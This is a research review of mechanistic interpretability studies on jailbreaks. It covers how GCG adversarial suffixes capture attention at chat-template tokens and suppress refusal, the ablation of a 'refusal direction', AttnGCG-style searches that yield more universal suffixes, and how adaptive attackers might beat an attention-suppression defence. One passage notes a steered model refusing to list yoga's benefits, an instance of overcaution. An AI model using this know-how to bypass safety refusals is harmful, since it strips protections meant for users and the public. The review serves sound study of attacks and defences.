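The second run has to block all the template tokens and the whole reply. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) explains why, using a model that answers questions about images. Its knockout stopped the answer position from attending to the question, but the tokens between them could still attend to the question and pass its content on. In the cinema example, blocking only the last template token would let the earlier ones do the same. The experiment also needs a control that blocks a similar amount of attention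 to other tokens, since any large disturbance might change the reply.

Nobody appears to have published this test on optimized prefixes. Ben-Tov and colleagues applied knockout only to suffixes, which the request's tokens can't attend to even without knockout, and left other types of attack to future work.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) comes closest. It studied attacks in which the attacker writes the opening words of the reply, and blocked the rest of the reply's attention to those words. Blocking in an early window raised the refusal rate from 3% to 24%, though most of the attacks still worked. The rate was 1% in a control that blocked a matching amount of other attention. Blocking in a late window had no effect. This fits the curves for prefixes, since it shows that early attention to an attacker's text can matter even when late attention does not. However, the supplied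 opening comes after the request and cannot change the request's vectors, so the experiment does not test the indirect route.

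## What happens when attention is blocked, restored, raised or lowered

Successful suffixes tend to dominate the information that the template tokens receive through attention, but only experiments that change attention can show whether this causes the model to answer. Researchers have run four kinds of these experiments, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Intervention | What researchers change | What a clear result can show |
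|---|---|---|
| Blocking | They stop chosen tokens from attending to the suffix | The attack needs that path |
| Restoring | They copy internal values from a successful attack into a failed one | Those values are enough to make the attack work |
| Raising | They reward the search for suffixes that attract attention | Aiming for attention yields better suffixes |
| Lowering | They weaken the strongest contributions while the model runs | The attack needs strong contributions |

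### Blocking the path from the suffix

In an attention knockout, the model runs as usual except that chosen positions cannot attend to chosen earlier ones. The program lowers the blocked tokens' scores before the softmax, so that their weight disappears and the remaining weights again add up to 1. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* uses a version with adjustable strength. Adding $\ln(1-\lambda)$ to a score multiplies its exponential by $1-\lambda$, so $\lambda = 1$ removes the token and $\lambda = 0.5$ halves its exponential. If the blocked tokens had a combined weight of $A$, the weight of every other token becomes

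$$a'_j = \frac{a_j}{1 - \lambda A}$$

Take the invented head from the cinema example, in which four suffix tokens held 81% of the weight.

| State of the head | Request | Other old token | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the suffix was added | 60% | 40% | – |
| With the suffix | 11% | 7% | 81% |
| Suffix half blocked ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 19% | 13% | 69% |
| Suffix blocked ($\lambda = 1$) | 60% | 40% | 0% |
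| Suffix's contribution deleted after the softmax | 11% | 7% | 0% |

A full knockout removes the suffix's content and also gives the request its old weight back. If the chatbot then refuses, the attack depends on the blocked path, but either change could be the reason. Deleting the suffix's contribution after the softmax, as in the last row, would remove the content without returning any weight to the request. The difference matters because the attention-capture explanation includes the request's loss of influence as part of the cause.

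Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the template tokens to the suffix in 1,000 successful GCG attacks. Nearly all of the attacks then failed.

The architecture makes this result almost inevitable, because the suffix can affect the first token of the reply only through the template tokens. If none of them can attend to the suffix in any layer, the model predicts the first token as if the suffix were absent, apart from the shift in position. A model that refuses the plain request will therefore usually start to refuse. The result confirms that the knockout works and that the attack doesn't succeed later in the reply, even though the reply's tokens can still attend to the suffix.

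In a second version of the experiment, Ben-Tov and colleagues kept the block in place but supplied the affirmative opening themselves, so the reply began with agreement regardless of what the template tokens contained. Most suffixes still lost more than 60% of their successes, which should not have happened if their only effect were to produce "Sure". The template tokens must therefore carry something from the suffix that the model continues to use after the opening. In the cinema example, the chatbot would begin "Sure, here is how the film ends" but often still decline to give the ending.

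### Blocking the path from a supplied opening

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* used a knockout to cut the early reply off from an opening the attacker had written, in an attack with no suffix. This raised refusals only from 3% to 24%, whereas the suffix attacks failed almost completely.

Much of this contrast comes from where the two experiments intervene. Blocking attention from the template tokens to the suffix acts before the reply exists, so it stops the attack from starting. Blocking attention to a supplied opening acts later. The model computes the first new token from the opening's last token, which the knockout can't change, so the experiment can test only whether the model has to keep attending to the attacker's words to continue.

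The outcome measure makes the gap look even larger. A reply may not refuse and still fail to answer, and an automated check of content gave a stronger result than counting refusals.

| Condition on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 100 prompts | Refusals | Replies with harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, nothing blocked | 3% | 51% |
| Opening blocked in the early part of the reply | 24% | 18% |
| Opening blocked throughout the reply | 29% | 3% |
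| Opening blocked in the late part only | 4% | 53% |
| Equal weight removed from other prompt tokens, early part | 1% | 50% |

Judged by content, the early block removed about 65% of the harmful replies, close to what most suffixes lost in the second experiment by Ben-Tov and colleagues. The two figures concern different paths and different judges, so the match may be a coincidence. But the 24% figure does not show that early attention to the attacker's words hardly matters.

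The control, in the last row of the table, blocks other prompt tokens whose combined attention weight matches that of the opening. The weights had to match because attention sinks hold far more weight than the words of the opening, so blocking an arbitrary stretch of the prompt could have removed a much larger or smaller share of attention. Blocking the matched tokens changed almost nothing, so the effect comes from the attacker's words in particular. Blocking at half strength also had no effect, with refusals staying at 3%. In a second model, Phi-3-mini, the full early block gave nearly the same result, with 25% refusals against 1% in the control.

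The study repeated the experiment on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has no safety training and so no trained refusal to restore. Blocking attention from the early reply to the opening cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. On the 7-billion-parameter base model, harmful content fell from 68% to 30%, against 66% in the control. The base models depend on the opening in much the same way as the chat model, so the main effect is a language model's ordinary tendency to continue the preceding text. Safety training mostly affects what the chat model does when it cannot attend to the opening, which is to fall back on refusing.

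The base-model test shows that a knockout can restore refusal without affecting any mechanism specific to safety. It doesn't settle whether the same is true of GCG suffixes, because those suffixes are found by searching against a model that refuses, and they act on template tokens that mean little to a base model.

The two lines of work also have conflicting results on whether a supplied opening alone is enough to make a model comply. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, supplying "Sure, here is" made the model comply with 97 of 100 harmful requests. If the models that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested behaved like that, cutting off the suffix would have made little difference once the opening was in place. Models probably differ in how readily an opening alone makes them comply. In the supplied-opening study, Qwen2.5-7B still refused 24% of the time, and the smaller model's refusal rate ranged from 0% to 37% across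 six openings. Lenient scoring is a less likely explanation. Of 48 replies that the study's phrase list had counted as compliance, an automated content check confirmed 36, and a manual reading of the other 12 confirmed nine more.

### Restoring a failed attack

Activation patching copies a model's internal values from one run into another. Suppose one suffix makes the cinema chatbot give away an ending and another fails on the same question. The program runs the model on the successful prompt and stores its internal values. It then runs the failed prompt, replaces the values at chosen positions with the stored ones and lets the model write its reply. If the chatbot now gives away the ending, the copied values were enough to turn that refusal into an answer.

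Ben-Tov and colleagues tested patching on 300 matched pairs of successful and failed attacks. Copying only the template tokens' activations from the successful attack into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. The patched prompts did not contain the successful suffix, so the model could not attend to it while generating the reply. In most cases, the information the suffix had passed to the template tokens was enough.

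Part of this result also follows from the method, because a patch that covers the last template token up to the final layer fixes the first token of the reply. The patch does not fix the later tokens, which can attend to the request, the failed suffix and the patched template tokens. In most pairs, the model went on to answer. Together with the second knockout experiment, this suggests that the template tokens store more than the choice of "Sure" as the first token.

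Patching whole vectors is imprecise and can mislead, as an experiment in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* shows. To restore refusal under a supplied opening, the study replaced the vector at the start of the reply with the average vector from harmful prompts, and the model refused every time. In the control, the average vector from harmless prompts also produced 100% refusal, so the result does not show that the vector carried information about harm. Almost any foreign vector at that position broke the continuation, and the model defaulted to refusing.

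This objection is weaker for the 300 pairs. Breaking a model's computation can easily produce a refusal or nonsense, but it is much less likely to produce a coherent answer to a request the model was about to decline. Still, patching the template tokens copies everything in their vectors, including the effects of attention, the feedforward networks and the request as the successful run had processed it. The patch shows where the information is, but it doesn't show that the suffix affected those vectors by taking an unusually large share of attention; the evidence for that is the dominance score.

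The same study found a more selective way to restore refusal. It averaged the model's internal vectors over the early part of replies in which the model refused, then subtracted the same average for replies in which the supplied opening had made it comply. Adding this difference during new attacked runs raised refusals from about 0% to 74% on 100 prompts not used to compute it. A random vector of the same length restored none. On harmless prompts with the same opening, refusals rose only from 12% to 18%, so the added vector did not make the model refuse everything. Phi-3-mini again behaved similarly, refusing 69% of the time with the difference vector and 2% with the random one.

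Even a well-controlled result of this kind shows only that a change is enough to produce the behaviour, and real attacks may produce it in another way. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), altering the outputs of 8 to 21 attention heads, out of hundreds, made models comply with harmful requests they had almost always refused, while altering randomly chosen heads did not. The paper calls this a sufficient pathway and does not claim that actual jailbreaks use only that one.

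### What "shallow" means

Ben-Tov and colleagues describe the mechanism as shallow because it acts at the template tokens, immediately before the model starts to write. "Shallow" here refers to distance along the text, not to layers. In the one attack they plotted in detail, the suffix dominated only in the model's later layers.

"Shallow" has a related use in work on safety training. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* starts from 2025 results by Qi and colleagues, who call safety alignment shallow because the first few tokens of the reply largely decide whether the model refuses. A suffix that takes over the template tokens acts at the last place where it can still influence all of those first tokens.

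Restoring the refusing state only at the start of the reply led 13% of the attacked runs to end in refusal. Restoring it over the first half of the measured stretch raised this to 74%, and restoring it over the whole stretch raised it to 78%. The decision whether to refuse seems to form over several tokens and then become hard to reverse, which would also explain why blocking attention late had no effect.

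A mechanism can be shallow in this sense and still be spread across many parts of the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) looked for features (recurring patterns of internal activity) that grew stronger when an attack succeeded. For each of four successful attacks, the researchers switched off the three features that had grown most, but the model still didn't refuse. They suggest that the attacks act through many features, so others compensate for the missing ones. Four cases are very few, since an intervention that worked half the time would still fail on all four about once in 16 tries. But the result fits the earlier finding that patches succeeded when they replaced entire vectors at several positions, while smaller changes did little.

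### Raising attention to the suffix

Blocking and patching start from existing suffixes, while *AttnGCG* changes the search that produces them. It combines the usual GCG loss with a term that falls when the opening's tokens give more attention weight to the suffix, and the search minimizes the weighted total. The rest of GCG is unchanged.

In 2024, adding this extra term to the search raised the average attack success rate over seven open models from 64.3% to 70.6%, as judged by GPT-4. The rate rose on every model, by between 1 and 12 points. With 100 requests per model, even the largest gain could be luck on its own. But if the term had no effect and each model's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, all seven would rise only once in 128 tries. The term also added 5 points to the success rate of searches that began from the readable jailbreaks of ICA or AutoDAN.

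Measured with a list of refusal phrases, the average rose less, from 74.1% to 78.0%, so the gap between the two judges narrowed from 9.8 to 7.4 points. That gap consists largely of replies that avoid a stock refusal but don't answer the request. Drawing attention to the suffix therefore produced more agreeable openings and apparently also made the agreement more likely to lead to an answer.

The effect was larger for suffixes shared between requests. When *AttnGCG* optimized one suffix per model on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others, the average success rate was 80.3% for plain GCG and 91.7% with the attention term. The biggest gain was on Llama-3-8B, from 55% to 79%. These averages come from only seven pairs of suffixes, and the result of a single GCG run depends a good deal on luck.

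These figures are dated, and the same suffixes hardly worked on the newest commercial models of the time. On Gemini-1.5-Flash, the average success rate was 0.5% for plain GCG and 1% with the attention term, too low to tell whether the term helped.

Ben-Tov and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025, with an added term that rewards attention capture, and measured universality.

| Model family | Universality, plain GCG | With the attention term | Gain in points | Ratio |
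|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 11.2% | 20.9% | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| Llama | 2.1% | 9.5% | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| Qwen | 35.1% | 38.6% | 3.5 | 1.1 |

The extra term added no computation, so a longer search can't explain the gains. The gains varied greatly between models. The ratio exaggerates the effect on Llama, where even the improved suffixes failed on nine out of ten requests. The change was small on Qwen, where plain GCG already did best.

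This is causal evidence that aiming for attention leads the search to better suffixes. It does not establish that higher attention makes a suffix better, because the experiment did not vary attention while holding the suffix fixed. A search with a different loss ends with different tokens, which have different values as well as different keys, and the improvement might come from the values. The new term might also help the search in another way, for instance by moving it out of places where no single replacement lowers the original loss.

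Other changes to the loss can bring similarly large gains. The rewritten target opening that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested on Gemma-3-12B also raised universality by more than half, though it did not involve attention. So a gain alone does not show that attention is the mechanism. A stricter experiment would include an otherwise identical search that is penalized for attention to the suffix. If that search reached the same loss on the opening but its suffixes worked on fewer requests, the case for attention would be much stronger.

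### Why capture might make a suffix universal

Ben-Tov and colleagues also compared suffixes from many searches and found that those that capture more attention tend to work on more requests. The correlation between capture strength and universality was 0.55.

The formula for a head's output suggests why. If a suffix takes weight $\lambda$ (here the suffix's share, as in the earlier formula), the output is $(1-\lambda)\,o_{\text{old}} + \lambda\, o_{\text{new}}$. Now give the same suffix to two different requests, A and B. Suppose that its weight and its own content are the same in both prompts. The suffix's part cancels when we subtract one output from the other:

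$$\text{output}_A - \text{output}_B = (1-\lambda)\,(o_{\text{old},A} - o_{\text{old},B})$$

The filler from the cinema example took 7% of the attention weight, leaving 93% of the original difference between the requests. The strong suffix took 81%, leaving only 19%. With that suffix, "Tell me how the film ends" and "Who turns out to be the murderer?" are nearly the same prompt for that head, so the suffix should have the same effect on both.

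The cancellation is only approximate in a real model, because the suffix's tokens can attend to the request and pick up some of its content. Strong capture can also make the effect uniform across requests without producing the effect the attacker wants, since the effect depends on the suffix's values. For example, a suffix of film reviews with very well-matched keys would make the head's output nearly the same for every request, and the chatbot would respond to them all in the same unhelpful way.

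The measurements of capture cover only the template tokens. Every token the model then generates can attend directly to the request, which would explain how the model can still answer it.

A correlation of 0.55 is moderate and accounts for about 30% of the variation in universality (0.55² ≈ 0.30). Some of the rest is surely measurement noise, and some must come from the content of the suffix. Part of the correlation could also arise without any direct effect of attention. A successful search may produce tokens with both well-matched keys and effective values, in which case strong capture would accompany universality without causing it. This is less of a worry because when researchers added an attention term to the search to increase capture, universality also rose.

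### Lowering the strongest contributions

Ben-Tov and colleagues then intervened in the opposite direction, suppressing the strongest 1% of contributions passing through attention while the model processed a prompt. The method selects contributions by strength, so it does not need to identify which tokens belong to an attack. This makes it usable as a defence, because a chat service cannot know in advance where a user's question ends and an adversarial suffix begins.

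The suppression cut the attack success rate from 60% on each of three models to 9%, 16% and 24%. The models' scores on general tests of ability fell by about two percentage points or less.

As evidence about the mechanism, this intervention has an advantage over the attention-augmented search because it leaves the suffixes unchanged. It also improves on the first knockout experiment, where cutting the suffix off completely was bound to change the opening. Here the suffix loses only its unusually strong connections, and most attacks still fail. The small losses on general tests make it unlikely that the model refused because the intervention had damaged it. Up to 24% of attacks still succeeded, which must have been because of the contributions that remained.

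*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. Both figures are relative changes. A 276% increase is possible only from a starting success rate below 27%, because the rate cannot exceed 100%. The 84% cut is close to the best result of the 1% suppression.

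That finding complicates the usual picture of a sink as a token that receives attention weight but adds almost nothing. The paper attributes the effect of the sinks inside a suffix to what they add to the residual stream, which weakens the tendency to refuse. Sinks that added almost nothing could influence the output only by reducing what other tokens contribute.

Suppressing strong contributions from single tokens may do harm that average scores on general tests miss. Such contributions are presumably useful in ordinary prompts, for example when one word reverses the meaning of an instruction. If a user asks a chatbot for "anything except horror", the word "except" needs to have a lot of influence on the answer. On a test with few prompts like this, the average score could drop by two points while performance on those prompts fell further. This is a guess, and checking it would take a test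 built around such prompts.

The larger gap in the evidence is that nobody tested the defence against attackers who adapt to it. GCG found the suffixes on models without suppression, and its search did not penalise reliance on a few very strong contributions. An attacker who knew of the defence could search against the protected model, where the exact test would keep only suffixes that work despite the suppression. The fall from 60% therefore measures protection against existing suffixes, and protection against new ones could be much weaker.

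The same test would also reveal more about the mechanism than any of the experiments so far, which show, at most, that the suffixes GCG happens to find depend on strong attention. If an adaptive search found few working suffixes under suppression, capture would be close to a requirement for this kind of attack. If it found many, capture would be only an easy method that the search uses when nothing blocks it. The successful prefixes that Eddoubi and colleagues examined did not dominate attention in the later layers, which suggests that attacks can work in other ways, at least when the adversarial tokens come before the request.

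### Attention paid by the suffix itself

In *Attention Eclipse*, Zaree, Mamun and colleagues (2025) found that existing jailbreaks succeed more often when, among other changes, the suffix's tokens attend less to the harmful part of the request. This looks at first like a counterexample, because one of the changes that strengthen the attack weakens a form of attention.

Zaree and colleagues weaken the attention from the suffix to the request, whereas attention capture concerns the attention from the template tokens and the reply to the suffix. The first can fall while the second rises or stays the same, so the finding doesn't contradict the attention-capture account. It doesn't confirm the account either, because their attention maps show how much each part of the prompt attends to the harmful words, not how much the template tokens attend to the suffix.

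The result does give a reason to look at the suffix's content as well as its share of attention. A suffix that attends to the request carries some of the request's meaning in its own vectors. If the template tokens then take most of their input from the suffix, they receive that meaning too, perhaps including the information that leads the model to refuse. In the cinema example, a suffix could receive nearly all the attention and still trigger a refusal if its vectors held a strong trace of "how the film ends", which the chatbot was trained to withhold. This may be one reason why failed GCG suffixes sometimes have high dominance scores, though nobody has yet compared failed and successful suffixes on how much of the request they carry.

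## What happens to refusal inside the model

Attention capture can explain a jailbreak only if the diverted attention would otherwise have led the model to refuse. To test this, researchers need to measure how strongly a model tends towards refusal before it writes anything. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues developed such a measure in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) and used it to examine what an adversarial suffix does.

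### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through each model and recorded the residual stream at every template token after the request, in every layer. For one layer and one token position, let $\mu$ be the average vector over the harmful requests and $\nu$ the average over the harmless ones. The difference between them is a candidate for the refusal direction:

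$$r = \mu - \nu$$

A model with 30 layers and five such template tokens yields 150 candidates. The researchers tested each candidate on a separate set of requests and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

Removing the direction is called directional ablation. If $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, ablation replaces each vector $x$ in the residual stream with

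$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

so that nothing is left along $\hat r$. In the opposite intervention, the program adds $r$ to the vectors in the layer it came from.

Suppose the cinema chatbot's vectors have only two numbers. They average (3, 1) for questions about endings, which it refuses to answer, and (1, 1) for questions about running times, which it answers. The difference is (2, 0), so $\hat r$ is (1, 0). Ablation changes the vector for a new question about an ending from (2.8, 1.5) to (0, 1.5). Adding the difference changes the vector for a question about a running time from (1.1, 0.9) to (3.1, 0.9), which is close to the average for refused questions.

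The method worked on 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but refused far fewer after ablation. After addition, they refused harmless requests too. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Ablation left most scores on three tests of general ability almost unchanged, so the drop in refusals did not come from general damage to the models.

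The "refusal direction" is named for the effect of changing it. Arditi and colleagues say that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. The direction also doesn't account for every refusal. With it removed, Llama-2-7B complied with 79.9% of a set of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default safety prompt. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, after an attacker had supplied the opening of the reply, adding back the difference between whole vectors restored refusal, but adding back a single direction did not.

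### The refusal direction under an adversarial suffix

Arditi and colleagues studied the effect of suffixes on the smallest of the 13 models, Qwen 1.8B Chat, using one adversarial suffix that worked on many requests. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one without a suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and, as a control, with a new random suffix of the same length. They also ran 128 harmless requests to measure how strongly the refusal direction is normally present when the model answers.

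At the last token of the prompt, the vectors for harmful requests were strongly aligned with the refusal direction. They remained strongly aligned when a random suffix was added, but the adversarial suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of the harmless requests.

The measure of alignment was the cosine of the angle between each vector and the refusal direction. This cosine can fall even when the component along the refusal direction stays the same. In the cinema example, the vector (2.8, 1.5) has a cosine of 0.88 with $\hat r$. If a suffix changed it to (2.8, 6), the cosine would drop to 0.42, although the component along $\hat r$ would still be 2.8. A low cosine could therefore mean that the component along the refusal direction has shrunk, or that the suffix has added a large component in other directions.

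Each attention head adds its output to the residual stream, so the dot product of that output with the refusal direction $\hat r$ measures the head's direct contribution to refusal. Arditi and colleagues chose the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. These heads contributed much less with the adversarial suffix than with a random suffix or no suffix.

From the last token, the eight heads normally attended mostly to the request. Adding the adversarial suffix shifted their attention from the request to the suffix, far more than adding a random suffix of the same length did.

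This is the most direct link between attention capture and the failure to refuse. The dominance score adds up all the heads in a layer, whatever they do, whereas these eight heads are known to write to the refusal direction. But all 128 requests used the same suffix, so the results show that the effect holds across requests, but not whether other suffixes work the same way, as the researchers acknowledge. They also observed the heads' attention without changing it, so the shift could accompany the loss of refusal without being its main cause.

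*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers a little evidence from an existing collection of adversarial suffixes, which it used because GCG did not work on either of its two models. Some tokens in these suffixes strongly influenced whether the model refused and affected internal features related to refusal.

### Hiding the request or adding content

A suffix that draws attention away from the request could prevent a refusal in two ways. It could hide the request from the heads that trigger refusal, so that they have little to react to. Or it could add content of its own that pushes the model towards compliance. A head's contribution to refusal makes the difference precise. At the last template token it is

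$$c = \sum_{j} a_j\, s_j, \qquad s_j = v_j W_O \cdot \hat r$$

where $a_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $s_j$ is how strongly that token's content pushes towards refusal in this head. Hiding lowers $a_j$ for the request's tokens. Adding content requires negative values of $s_j$ for the suffix's tokens.

In an example with invented numbers, one attention head in the cinema chatbot gives half of its attention to the words "how the film ends", which push towards refusal with a strength of 4. The other original tokens push neither way.

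| Case | Request's weight | Request's contribution | Suffix's weight | Suffix's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 0.5 | +2.0 | – | – | +2.0 |
| Suffix only hides | 0.1 | +0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Suffix mainly adds | 0.4 | +1.6 | 0.2 | −1.2 | +0.4 |
| Suffix does both | 0.1 | +0.4 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

Hiding and adding can produce the same total, so researchers can't tell them apart from the head's output or the residual stream alone. They have to split the contribution by token or find another situation in which the two explanations would lead to different results.

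| Measurement | If the suffix only hides | If it mainly adds content |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the request in the heads that trigger refusal | Falls much more than with ordinary text | Falls about as much as with ordinary text |
| The suffix's own contribution to refusal | Close to zero | Negative |
| Refusal direction at the last template token | Falls to about the level of a harmless request | Can fall below that level |
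| Same suffix after a harmless request | Little change | Moves the model further from refusal |

The attention results on Qwen 1.8B fit the hiding account, since the eight heads' attention to the request fell much more with the suffix than with random text. Activation along the refusal direction also fell to about the level for harmless requests, and not clearly below it. These results count against the idea that the suffix works only by adding content, at least in those heads. The suffix could still both hide the request and add content, because the analysis didn't separate the suffix's contribution from the request's. A full attention knockout can't separate them either, since it changes both at once.

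The experiment in the last row of the table would take a suffix that makes the cinema chatbot reveal endings and add it to a question about running times. The hiding account predicts almost no change along the refusal direction, since the question contains nothing to hide. A drop clearly below the usual level for harmless questions would be evidence that the suffix adds content.

### Where information about harm survives

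A suffix can't change the vectors of the request before it, so any information about harm in those vectors remains after a successful attack. This may help explain why Arditi and colleagues found strong suppression of the refusal direction, whereas, as they note, the earlier *Representation Engineering* (2023) found that adversarial suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

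The two findings are compatible if the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, as Zhao and colleagues argue from their experiments on the request's last token and the last template token. When they also left out the template tokens after the request, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama-3-8B and from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2. The models presumably still recognized many of the requests as harmful, but this led to refusal less often. They still refused most requests, however, so refusal can also form at other tokens.

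*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* examined the last template token, where a suffix can interfere. The researchers took the refusal direction from a middle layer of two Llama models and worked backwards through the value and output matrices to find the direction in which each earlier attention head's output would feed it. They then compared each head's output along that direction on harmless requests, on harmful requests that the model refused, and on the same harmful requests inside successful attacks.

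An attention head counted as sensitive to harm if its outputs on harmful and harmless requests overlapped by less than half. These heads fell into three groups when harmful requests were compared with and without an attack.

| Heads in the early and middle layers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 416 | 480 |
| Sensitive to harm, similar output under attack | 80 | 43 |
| Sensitive to harm, suppressed under attack | 21 | 20 |
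| Sensitive to harm, stronger under attack | 17 | 19 |

Successful attacks therefore suppressed fewer than a quarter of the heads that respond to harm. If an attack hid the request from every head equally, many more should have stopped responding. Either any hiding is selective, or the remaining heads get information about harm from somewhere other than the request.

Some of the signal also survived in later layers. On Llama 2, the average size of the heads' activity along the refusal-related directions fell 44%, from 0.397 for refused requests to 0.222 for successful attacks. On Llama-3-8B, it fell 28%. Suppressing the heads that had grown stronger under attack reduced the remaining activity by another 18% and 14% respectively, so those heads supply part of it. But these averages ignore the sign of the activity, so a head that pushed hard against refusal would raise them as much as one that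 pushed equally hard towards it.

The researchers then divided each head's output among the tokens that produced it. The tokens of the harmful request contributed about the same small amount in the suppressed heads as in the strengthened ones. Nearly all of the difference between the two groups of heads came from the tokens the attack added. Their median contribution was about −1.5 in the suppressed heads and +1.5 in the strengthened ones, in units of the normal variation between harmless requests.

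The account of added content predicts the negative contributions from the attack's own tokens. But neutral tokens could also produce them, because the researchers subtracted the head's average for harmless requests from every token's content before multiplying by its attention weight. Suppose that this average is 1.5 units above zero. An attack token whose content pushes neither toward nor away from refusal would then count as −1.5 if it took all of the attention, and would look like a token that opposes refusal. Contributions calculated without the subtraction would show how much of the suppression comes from opposing content and how much from neutral tokens drawing attention away from other tokens.

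The heads that grew stronger may be reacting to the attack itself rather than to the harm in the request, since their extra activity came from the attack's tokens. This could still be useful for a defence. On a benchmark of adversarial prompts with Gemma-2B, a detector built from a wider set of internal signals scored 0.976, where 1 is perfect, while treating the model's own refusals as the detector scored 0.270. But a detector might do well partly by recognizing text that looks like an attack, so the high score doesn't establish that the model still understands the request.

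The study also pooled GCG with other attacks, including readable jailbreaks and long series of invented exchanges, and GCG may suppress different heads than the others do. More than 60% of the suppressed heads were in the first four layers, while the suffix that Ben-Tov and colleagues plotted on Gemma2-2B became dominant only after layer 15. If both patterns hold for GCG, part of the damage to refusal happens well before the layers where a dominance score shows capture most clearly.

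### Safety features at the last template token

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) examined GCG separately, on newer models. They built a direction for each of 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, language models wrote about 2,000 matched short stories, half for each concept. The direction is the difference between a model's average vectors on the two halves, which is also how the refusal direction is calculated.

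A faster version of GCG was used to generate suffixes for 520 AdvBench requests. In all three models, adding these suffixes moved the average vector at the last template token away from concepts such as resisting harmful requests framed as hypothetical, and towards their opposites.

The researchers next tried to undo the shift. For each model, they picked five of the directions that had changed most. Before the model began its reply, they pushed the vector at the last template token back along one of these directions at a time. A separate model scored the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 1.

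| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate without suffix | 1.5% | 6.5% | 0.6% |
| Attack success rate with suffix | 56.9% | 38.1% | 9.8% |
| Largest change in cosine | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average harm score with suffix | 0.527 | 0.340 | 0.101 |
| After a push towards the safe concepts | 0.079 | 0.201 | 0.091 |
| After a push in random directions | 0.377 | 0.332 | 0.103 |

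On Qwen3-8B, the push removed 85% of the harm score. A push of the same size in a random direction removed 28%, so some of the effect came from disturbing the model, but most of it depended on the direction. Under the original push, the model still gave substantive answers to 99.1% of harmless requests, so it was not refusing everything. The effect was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, where random directions did almost nothing. Changing the vector at one position is therefore enough to stop many of the attacks.

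The reported cosine shifts don't show whether the suffix hid part of the prompt's meaning or added something new. Each direction runs from one concept to its opposite, so a loss of "refuse" and a gain of "comply" lower the cosine in the same way. If the cinema chatbot's vector moved away from "keeps secrets" and towards "reveals secrets", the suffix might have hidden the question that made secrecy relevant or introduced something that favours disclosure. A comparison with harmless requests could help, as it did on Qwen 1.8B. A random suffix would also be a useful control, because the reported shifts compare an optimized suffix with no suffix.

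The concept names also need careful interpretation. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ten largest shifts included moves from inclusive to exclusive design and from removing barriers to erecting them, which have no obvious connection with most of the requests. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a strong reading for one concept may come from a nearby direction. The shifts in safety features may therefore reflect one broad change rather than several separate ones.

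A large shift in a model's safety features does not necessarily mean that attacks on it succeed often. Gemma-2-9B's largest shift was about as big as Llama-3.1-8B's, but attacks on Gemma succeeded about a quarter as often. The average shifts include failed attacks, so a suffix can evidently move a model's safety features without making it comply.

### Removing heads and redirecting them

If an attack works by keeping certain heads from attending to safety-relevant text, switching off those heads should have a similar effect. Srivastava and Panda tested this on heads that attend to the system prompt. They ranked every head in three models by the share of the reply tokens' attention that went to the system prompt, then set the outputs of up to 20 of the top heads to zero. In a separate experiment, they left the heads on and searched for tokens that would draw attention away from the system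 prompt in the layers where such heads were concentrated.

| Model | Refusals lost after removing up to 20 heads | Refusals lost after redirecting attention | Average fall in attention to the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 39 | 72 of 200 (36%) | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 of 49 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 of 50 | 2 of 200 (1%) | 46% |

Srivastava and Panda conclude that refusal depends on where these heads attend, not simply on whether they are present. Other parts of the network compensate for a missing head, but a head whose attention is redirected still writes to the residual stream, and later layers use its output as if it were normal. In terms of the two accounts, removing the heads only hides the system prompt from them, while redirecting their attention also replaces the prompt's content with something else. The contrast would suggest that hiding the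 prompt alone is not enough to stop refusal.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the numbers, partly because Srivastava and Panda used a list of phrases to detect refusals. Such lists also count evasive replies as successes, although they argue that their list cannot inflate the success rate. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) tested suffixes on Llama-2-7B and measured a success rate of 76% to 91% with a phrase list, but only 0% to 9% with two classifiers that judged the content. Even without a suffix, the phrase list gave a success rate of 39%. Some of the replies that Srivastava and Panda counted as compliance may therefore have been irrelevant or incoherent, though they print a few that did comply.

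The choice of heads is a more basic problem. A head that attends to the system prompt doesn't necessarily contribute to refusal. It may instead process the prompt's language, format or task. Chat models also refuse many harmful requests without a system prompt, so heads that attend to the request could be enough for refusal. Removing the eight heads that Arditi and colleagues identified by their contribution to refusal would better test whether a model can refuse without its refusal heads.

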